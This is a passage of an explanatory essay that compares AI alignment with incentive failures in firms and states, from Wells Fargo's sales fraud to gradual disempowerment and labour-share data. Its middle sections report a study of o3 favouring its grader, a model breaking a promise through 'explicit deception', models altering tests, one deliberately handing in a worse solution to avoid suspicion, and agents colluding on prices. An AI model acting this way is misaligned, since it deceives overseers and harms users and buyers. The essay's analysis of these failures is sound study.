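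- *Extremal.* Customers with four accounts may be more loyal than customers with two, but hardly anyone needs twenty.
- *Causal.* Loyal customers open more accounts, but opening more accounts for a customer doesn't make them loyal.
- *Adversarial.* Staff who want the reward may open accounts that nobody asked for.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a banker divides her day between selling and helping customers, finds an hour of either equally tiring, and earns

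pay = salary + β₁ × hours selling + β₂ × hours helping.

She will do both only if β₁ = β₂. If the bank can't observe how much she helps, β₂ has to be zero. Any commission on sales then gives her a reason to spend all her time selling.

For example, she might be willing to work eight hours for her salary alone and to divide them between selling and helping customers as the bank asks. If the value of her work is the hours of selling multiplied by the hours of helping, an even split is worth 4 × 4 = 16. A commission might persuade her to work ten hours, but she would spend all ten selling, so her work would be worth 10 × 0 = 0. The bank therefore does better by paying only a salary, even though it can measure sales perfectly. Real jobs are less extreme, because people often enjoy helping customers and good service can itself increase sales.

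*Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves a related result for machines. Suppose people value many things that compete for the same resources, and an AI's reward covers only some of those things. Under certain conditions, an AI that keeps increasing its reward will eventually push people's well-being below any given level, because it takes resources from everything the reward omits. Letting people revise the reward as they see its effects can prevent this.

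A contract could avoid these problems if it specified the right action in every possible situation. Economists call such a contract complete, and nobody can write one. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a complete contract for a language model would require a correct reward for every possible answer to every possible input.

In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with incomplete contracts and suggested that AI researchers study how people manage with such contracts. Suppose a removal firm agrees to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the workers walk around it because law and custom cover what the contract leaves out. A robot that earns a reward only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

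AI systems have since become much better at filling such gaps. In 2022, Korinek and Balwit still worried that a phone assistant told to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. might call its owner's boss instead of his brother. Today's language models have learned much about law and custom from human writing. But an AI system, like an employee, can learn what people expect and still do something else.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

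From 1998, Wells Fargo, the bank whose staff invented accounts to meet their targets, focused on selling its existing customers more products, such as savings accounts and credit cards. It called this the foundation of its business model, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, although its official values put the customer's needs first.

The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo found that sales targets in the bank's branches generally rose every year. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day earned a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 earned $800. Daily rankings showed who was behind, and people who missed their targets feared for their jobs. Staff who cheated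 mentioned this pressure far more often than the bonuses.

Some staff forged customers' signatures to open accounts, and others opened accounts for their relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts and the manager's husband had 21. Internal investigators recorded 63 cases of manipulated sales in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004.

Carrie Tolstedt, who ran Wells Fargo's retail bank for many years, wrote in 2004 that a bank that rewarded daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". Wells Fargo also used other measures, but some staff found ways around those too.

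| Measure | What the bank wanted to know | How some staff improved their results |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | Are customers giving us more business? | They opened accounts without permission |
| Share of new accounts containing money | Do customers want these accounts? | They moved money from the customer's other accounts, or briefly deposited their own |
| Customer surveys | Are customers satisfied? | They entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't reach unhappy customers |

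Consultants later found about 1.5 million accounts that staff might have opened without permission and funded in this way. Even honest managers had a reason to do no more than the measure required. A regional leader in Arizona told one manager to keep the share of funded accounts above the 87.5 per cent guideline, and warned of the "opportunity costs" of aiming for 100.

But Goodhart's law explains only part of the failure, because the measures still contained useful information. The share of new accounts containing money fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, and several regional leaders complained that the targets were too high. The retail bank's leaders kept the targets because they feared that stricter standards would reduce genuine sales too. They were also reassured that the bank dismissed only about 1 per cent of its retail staff each year for cheating. That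 figure excluded staff who had not been caught, and over several years the dismissals added up to far more than 1 per cent.

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, direct alignment between the bank and its staff failed, because empty accounts brought in little money and eventually damaged the bank's reputation. Social alignment failed too. Wells Fargo admitted to the Department of Justice that it had collected millions of dollars in fees and interest it was not entitled to. Staff who brought in that money served the bank's short-term interest in profit but harmed customers.

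The directors who commissioned the investigation had an obvious motive to blame the executives, but the bank later admitted much the same facts. Recorded allegations of cheating peaked in late 2013, when newspaper articles drew attention to the problem, so the peak may partly reflect people reporting more of the cheating. The share of new accounts containing money is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on complaints. That share began to recover in 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of its targets and investigated more, and it had passed 95 per cent by 2016. Because the bank made both changes at about the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed.

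Wells Fargo abolished its sales targets in September 2016, after dismissing about 5,300 people. It agreed that year to pay regulators $185 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*.

### A model that sided with its grader

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores what a model does and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. They hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

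*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

1. They generated thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles, which claimed that the grader rewards one thing and that the company's leaders want the opposite.
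2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how often each one took a particular action.

The result is a difference between two rates:

gap = rate when the grader favours the action and the leaders oppose it − rate when the grader opposes it and the leaders favour it.

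A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The researchers couldn't state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour. They also needed the grader's preference to conflict with someone else's, because a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

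They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of training, all without safety training. On neutral questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, later versions sided with the grader against users and leaders more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against leaders, the results changed comparatively little during training.

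The researchers then tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| What the documents claimed | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

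The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leaders counted any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would only run tests on the code, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and carried it out. Like the bankers, it had one set of instructions about values and another about what counted towards its score, and it followed the second.

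This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. To check it, they built one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leaders. The method mostly identified whom each model was built to please, though it was less successful with the one built to please users.

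Rewarding cheating seems to make the tendency stronger. Another group had trained two models on programming tasks that the models could pass by altering the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models, using a question of coding style. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2.

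Released models also cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite the research organisation METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a secret set of tests contained. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like these models, the bankers who entered false phone numbers hid evidence from the people checking their work.

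The economics of pay applies to AI only up to a point. Korinek and Balwit note that economists usually take an employee's goals as given and look for incentives that suit them, but AI developers have to give a system its goals. Wells Fargo's targets tempted people who already wanted to keep their jobs, whereas reinforcement learning can change what a model tends to pursue. If it produces a model that mainly seeks high scores, punishing the model for lying may only teach it to recognize when graders check for lies.

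Holmström and Milgrom's solution is also harder to apply to AI. A bank can pay its staff a fixed salary and rely on their willingness to do the job properly, but in reinforcement learning a model learns nothing from a reward that stays the same whatever it does. Developers can use less reinforcement learning and rely more on habits the model acquired in other ways, but the model may then be less capable.

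### Does surviving companies make AI safe?

The third conclusion assumes that AI resembles companies in the ways that made companies survivable. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning "precedented therefore harmless". Calling companies superintelligent without qualification is also misleading, because they greatly outperform individuals mainly on work that people can divide. AI has fewer such limits.

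Arbital lists several differences between companies and a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. No such machine exists, so we need to compare companies with existing AI systems.

Companies consist of people, who may refuse to cooperate. Even a tobacco company's staff would object to a plan to turn them into paperclips. Their personal interests also restrain the company. An executive who had a rival's boss murdered would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to others. Korinek and Balwit add that social disapproval affects companies only through the people who work for them. At Wells Fargo this restraint was weak. Managers objected for years without changing the sales targets, but current and former staff talked to reporters, whose articles exposed the problem.

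AI models can also refuse many harmful requests, but they do so because developers train them to, whereas a banker's conscience doesn't come from the bank's bonus scheme. The late version of o3 nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and usually broke it otherwise. Safety training may make honesty more robust, but Højmark and colleagues did not test that. So we can't assume that models will restrain an AI-run organisation the way employees sometimes restrain a company.

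Companies also work at human speed, because hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster. This gave the authorities time to correct Wells Fargo, though the correction took many years. Senior managers knew about the cheating by 2002, and the targets lasted until 2016. In 2018, the Federal Reserve restricted the bank's growth by limiting its assets to $1.95 trillion, and the limit lasted more than seven years, according to Banking Dive. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it only after the bank had improved its management and an outside reviewer had examined the changes.

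If AI agents did the same work 50 times as fast, they could fit those fourteen years of misconduct into less than four months. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that societies have survived inconsistent values and poor government partly because institutions and human thought are slow, and that AI removes this margin of error. They don't measure this effect, and some delays will remain because factories take time to build and courts take time to decide. Regulators can also use fast AI systems. Still, the slow correction of Wells Fargo is a poor guide to how much time we would have to correct AI agents.

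A growing company has to hire new people, who differ from those it already has, whereas an AI developer can run thousands of copies of one model. According to Arbital, copies of a paperclip maximiser would cooperate perfectly, but copies of today's models don't always act alike. Højmark and colleagues got opposite behaviour from two copies of the same model by training them on different documents. Copies in similar situations do share weaknesses, so a fault in a widely used model could appear everywhere at once. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, cheating was especially common in certain places, such as Los Angeles and Arizona, where some managers put staff under extreme pressure.

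Copying also makes AI easier to study than a company. Researchers can give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what earns reward and compare the results, whereas nobody can create two identical banks whose staff differ only in what they believe earns a bonus. Researchers can also go back to an earlier version of a model to find out when a problem began. Comparing copies in this way is close to the causal test for goals, which checks whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects.

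Companies are also poor at improving their own intelligence. They can't redesign their employees' brains, and Arbital notes that very few have even set up internal prediction markets, perhaps because the forecasts would embarrass overconfident managers. AI developers can change any part of a model, and AI systems now write much of the code that developers use to build new ones. People still supply the chips and decide which models to train, so no AI system yet improves itself without human help. But the difference from companies is already large, and it will grow if AI takes over more of the research.

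Finally, rivals of similar ability limit what every company can do, as do governments, customers and trading partners. A paperclip maximiser might escape these limits if it improved so quickly that a two-month lead became decisive. This had not happened by late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month, which suggests that neither was far ahead, at least in that kind of research.

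Rivals protect the public only if at least one of them has a reason to stop the others' abuses. AI developers use similar training methods, so their competing systems may have learned the same bad habits. Højmark and colleagues describe signs that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attend to their graders. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found such signs even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

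## What keeps economies and states serving people, and what AI changes

Companies depend on staff who can refuse to carry out a harmful plan. Economies and states depend on people in many more ways, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence is a large part of the reason they serve people at all. They think AI could end it without any machine rebelling and without any sudden jump in what machines can do. Their argument has six steps:

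1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, the second kind of influence disappears and the first weakens.
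4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one stops serving people, the others are more likely to stop too.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may even struggle to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate influence explicit and other influence implicit. The argument depends mostly on the third step. A strike, for example, is a deliberate attempt to change what an employer does, but it works only because the employer needs the workers. If AI could do their jobs, the workers could still walk out, but the employer would have no reason to give in.

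### Coffee, wages and spending

People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money and customers have money to spend. Most customers also earn their money by doing something others will pay for. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of US GDP and labour's share at about 60 per cent.

A simple calculation shows how the two are connected. Suppose people spend all of their pay and a quarter of all other income. If pay is a share L of national income, consumer spending is

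L + ¼(1 − L).

With L at 60 per cent, this gives 70 per cent, as in the United States. With L at 10 per cent, it gives 32.5 per cent. The quarter is only an assumption that fits the American figures, and people who received large dividends might spend more of them. If they didn't, about two-thirds of the economy would produce things for buyers other than consumers, such as data centres for companies. Prices would also change, as they did when Ana owned most of the bread and wine. Land and electricity would go to whoever could pay most for them.

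Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to replace people even if nobody likes the result. A company that insists on human oversight will be slower than its rivals. Developers can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes on human labour and must follow safety and minimum-wage rules, few of which apply to AI. And people who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, so employers may soon need AI because they can't find skilled workers.

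In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or government payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, they have to compete with AI systems for land, energy and raw materials, and can't afford enough.

### Taxes, soldiers and judges

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and apply the law. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive, since a government that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to offer schools and votes. Even dictators need people to staff the police. In August 1991, members of the Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed. Autonomous weapons would carry out such an order unless someone had designed them not to.

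Some governments can already do without their citizens' taxes because they have other income, such as oil revenue. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states tend to be more independent of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the tokens (units of text) that AI models process, also makes the comparison with rentier states and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after people.

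*Position* overstates the case, however, when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Oil wealth also doesn't always undermine democracy. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Its institutions were strong before the money arrived, which supports the advice to act early.

A state that ran on AI might look well governed, with less crime and faster services. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones. But citizens would find it harder to challenge a decision if nobody in the government fully understood how the AI had reached it.

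### Ideas that can spread without people

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes, spread because they are useful, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But all have needed people to pass them on, which has limited the harm they can do. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today.

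AI removes this limit if it can write, select and pass on ideas itself. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then make models from other companies behave similarly. Sydney did little harm and spread partly because people enjoyed reading about it, so the example shows only that AI can help preserve a pattern that nobody designed.

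Speed is a separate problem. People took years to become wary of junk email and online propaganda. If AI produced and tested new forms of persuasion much faster, people would have less time to learn how to resist each one.

### Why one system may not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that voters could make the state regulate the economy, or that a change in public opinion could restrain both the state and the economy.

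First, influence can work in either direction. Governments regulate companies, but tobacco companies spent decades using money to sway governments and public opinion. Second, a remedy may only move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, people depend on the state instead of employers, just when the state needs them less. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the state would make it more vulnerable to whatever manipulates them. Third, companies, governments and individuals are all tempted to embrace AI. Companies want profits from it, governments want to keep up with other governments, and some people want more acceptance for their relationships with chatbots.

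These reasons show only that correction can fail. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco advertising, and smoking fell in many rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those governments still needed healthy workers and the votes of people who had seen relatives die.

### Incentives are enough

The argument doesn't require an economy to have goals. Kulveit and colleagues say the process could happen without any deliberate action by AI, as people and institutions follow their own incentives. They use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, and a system can do this well or badly without having goals.

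An individualist can therefore accept the argument. It also passes Elster's test, at least for the economy, because there is a feedback loop in which companies that keep costly human staff lose business to those that don't. Critch's stories of automated companies trading with one another rely on the same competitive pressure. A follower of Hayek can accept the argument too, because if a market supplies whatever its buyers want, it will stop serving most people once they can no longer afford to buy much.

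One of the worse outcomes Kulveit and colleagues imagine is a state that puts its own survival and power above its citizens. This would need a further cause, such as rulers who want to stay in power, or the state being a group agent of the kind List describes. Competition between states could also favour such behaviour, but states are few and rarely disappear, so selection among them is probably weak.

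Whether companies can plan also affects how well the remedies work. If companies only responded to costs, a tax on AI labour would make them hire more people. But companies can also lobby against the tax or move abroad, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to. The effect on the remedy is the same whether the plan belongs to the company or to its managers.

### What the pay figures show

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that labour's share fell by ten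 points. For example, the 49.6 per cent leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, which broader measures of labour's share try to include.

To see how much has changed, we need a single measure over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one for businesses outside farming.

| Period | Labour's share of nonfarm business output |
|---|---|
| Much of the post-war period, until about 2000 | About 63% |
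| Since 2010 | Mostly 54–57% |
| Start of 2025 | 55.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The first figure comes from Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The second comes from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and the last two from International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). On this measure, labour's share had already fallen a long way before Kulveit and colleagues called it stable. About three-quarters of the fall came before 2025, so today's AI can't have caused most of it. But the share then fell 2.5 points in five quarters, much faster than before.

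Economists have several other explanations for the long decline, including earlier technology, the growth of a few very successful companies, and higher prices relative to costs. The New York Fed economists also found little or no shift in output towards industries that pay out less of their income in wages. The fall after the pandemic happened within industries and resembled the pattern in earlier recoveries. A fall within industries doesn't rule out AI, because a company that replaced its staff with AI would also lower labour's share in its own industry. But direct evidence of replacement is limited. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but some signs that AI was replacing younger ones.

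*The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) argues that the figures don't show shareholders gaining at workers' expense. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose 68 per cent, while dividends and interest paid to people rose 52 per cent. Rental income, which includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, rose 92 per cent. Profits that companies kept for reinvestment rose 168 per cent.

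Long finds the last figure reassuring because investment makes the economy more productive, but it is less reassuring if the worry is about control. Shareholders own those profits, but managers decide how to spend them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that this kind of income will go towards things people don't want. The figure doesn't show whether that is happening, since a company may reinvest in a bakery or a data centre.

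Household demand hasn't collapsed. Consumer spending was at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), or about 68 per cent of a GDP of roughly $33 trillion. Even a large fall in that share would not prove that people had lost control. It fell from 82 per cent in 1932 to about 53 per cent in 1942, according to the Bureau's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), when the government was buying weapons for a war that most voters supported.

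Kulveit and colleagues therefore want new measures, such as the share of GDP that goes to AI rather than to workers or owners, and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. These would come closer to measuring influence than pay does, but they would be harder to collect, because a manager who always approves an AI system's recommendations still appears to make the decisions.

### Would people let it happen?

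The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that in their account, feedback only makes things worse. He thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do long before it happens, as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Such reactions could slow AI, reverse its adoption or cause serious conflict. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI.

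There is already some evidence of a reaction. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped decide the American midterm elections of November 2026. Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, votes and revolutions at length. They claim that these will stop working once companies and governments no longer need people. So the disagreement is mostly about timing. If workers and voters act while employers and governments still depend on them, they can win protections that they could not win later. A slow change gives them more time to act but makes it harder to agree on when the situation has become urgent.

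### Owning the machines

If AI does all the work, people who own the machines could still live on the income from them. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that each person has only one brain but can accumulate any amount of capital. Income from work is therefore spread more evenly than income from capital, and inequality will rise by default if capital income replaces income from work.

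Owning property may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that English aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost influence to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, which suggests that owners lose control before they lose their comfortable lives.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents should act through companies with human owners, and considers the objection that this would speed up disempowerment. It replies that AI will become a larger part of the economy in any case, that governments can redistribute income to people who lose their jobs, and that an owner has no reason to let an AI agent spend the company's money on the agent's own aims. The last point assumes that the owner would notice such spending. A shareholder with a few shares in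 thousands of fast-moving companies would probably notice theft less easily than the owner of a shop.

Redistribution can leave people dependent on a state that may cut their payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and voters there have been able to punish politicians for a cut but not easily reverse it. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court allowed it. Two years later, voters elected a candidate who had promised to restore the full amount, but most payments since then have fallen short of it.

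### AI advisers and regulation

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people could have AI delegates that represent their interests faithfully and keep up with an automated economy. Such delegates could also make it easier to negotiate the contracts that groups of people fail to sign, helping millions of workers or consumers act together. But even a perfectly loyal delegate can't create bargaining power, so it won't get a good wage for someone whose work nobody needs. Loyalty isn't guaranteed either, since the experiments with OpenAI's o3 showed that training can make a model prioritize its grader over its users.

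Regulators could require human approval of important decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support jobs for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries may also avoid such rules for fear of growing more slowly than their rivals. If two economies start at the same size, and the one that requires human oversight grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 6, the second will be twice as large as the first after about 24 years. International agreements could prevent this, if governments can check that others are complying.

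In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes protecting human influence while accepting that this will be inefficient. Agencies that work on long-term risks would have budgets that politicians can't divert during a crisis, and people would have to deliberate on the most important decisions themselves so that they don't lose the ability. In Sahoo's simulation, weaker safeguards delayed the loss of human control by a decade or more without preventing it. The simulation describes imaginary institutions, so its dates aren't forecasts. The proposal to keep human skills in use doesn't depend on the simulation.

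### Economies of AI agents

AI agents can replace people in existing systems, but they can also form systems of their own. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence might first arise from a network of many specialised agents that exchange information and delegate tasks, even though no single agent has it. They call research on the safety of such networks distributional AGI safety, as *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) explains. A developer who tested each agent separately could miss what the network can do. Single models have since become very general, but companies also run them in large teams, so the problem of how they interact remains.

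Well-behaved agents can produce a bad result together. Suppose two AI agents sell the same product. It costs nothing to make, and its price in pounds is 12 minus the total number of units they sell.

| | Each agent sells | Price | Each agent's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents compete | 4 | £4 | £16 | £32 |
| Agents collude | 3 | £6 | £18 | £18 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay. Collusion gives the sellers £4 more in total and reduces the buyers' gain by £14. Each agent has made money, as its owner asked, and the two may never have exchanged a message about prices. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which language models learned to collude in this way without being told to. The colluding pair also behaves more like one agent than the competing pair does, because a single company that controlled the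 whole market would also choose to sell six units at £6.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that training each model to behave well can't solve this, so they propose institutions meant to make good behaviour the most rewarding choice for AI agents. Their governance graph sets out who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how to record and review the evidence. In the example, collusion earns each seller an extra £2. If a monitor catches it one time in ten, a fine of more than £20 makes collusion unprofitable on average.

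Human institutions work partly this way, but the comparison has limits. A fine deters an AI agent only if the agent's objectives include keeping money, or if its owner cares about the money and can correct the agent. If people can't follow what thousands of agents are doing, the monitors will have to be AI systems too, and they may share the faults of the agents they monitor.

### How cheating could spread

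AI agents might also learn to cheat from one another. Released models sometimes cheat when they work alone, and an agent that saw a teammate rewarded for cheating might copy the cheat, much as Alchian's managers copied successful firms. It might then cheat on new tasks too. Honeybees protect themselves by inspecting a site before dancing for it, but a similar check wouldn't help here, because the agent would find that the cheat did earn the reward.

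Finding cheaters close together in a network wouldn't prove they had copied each other, because neighbours might cheat for the same reason. To test for copying, researchers would have to show a cheat to randomly chosen agents and compare them with the rest.

Copying would be a problem for institutions that rely on catching offenders, because a cheat could spread before a monitor noticed it. Its spread would depend largely on how many agents see it. Suppose that seeing one cheat raises an agent's chance of cheating by 40 percentage points. If two new agents see each cheater's work, each cheater produces 0.8 new cheaters on average, and the cheating dies out. If three see it, each produces 1.2, and the cheating spreads. Hiding agents' work from one another would therefore slow the cheating, but it would also stop them from learning useful methods from each other, which is a large part of the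 reason for linking them.
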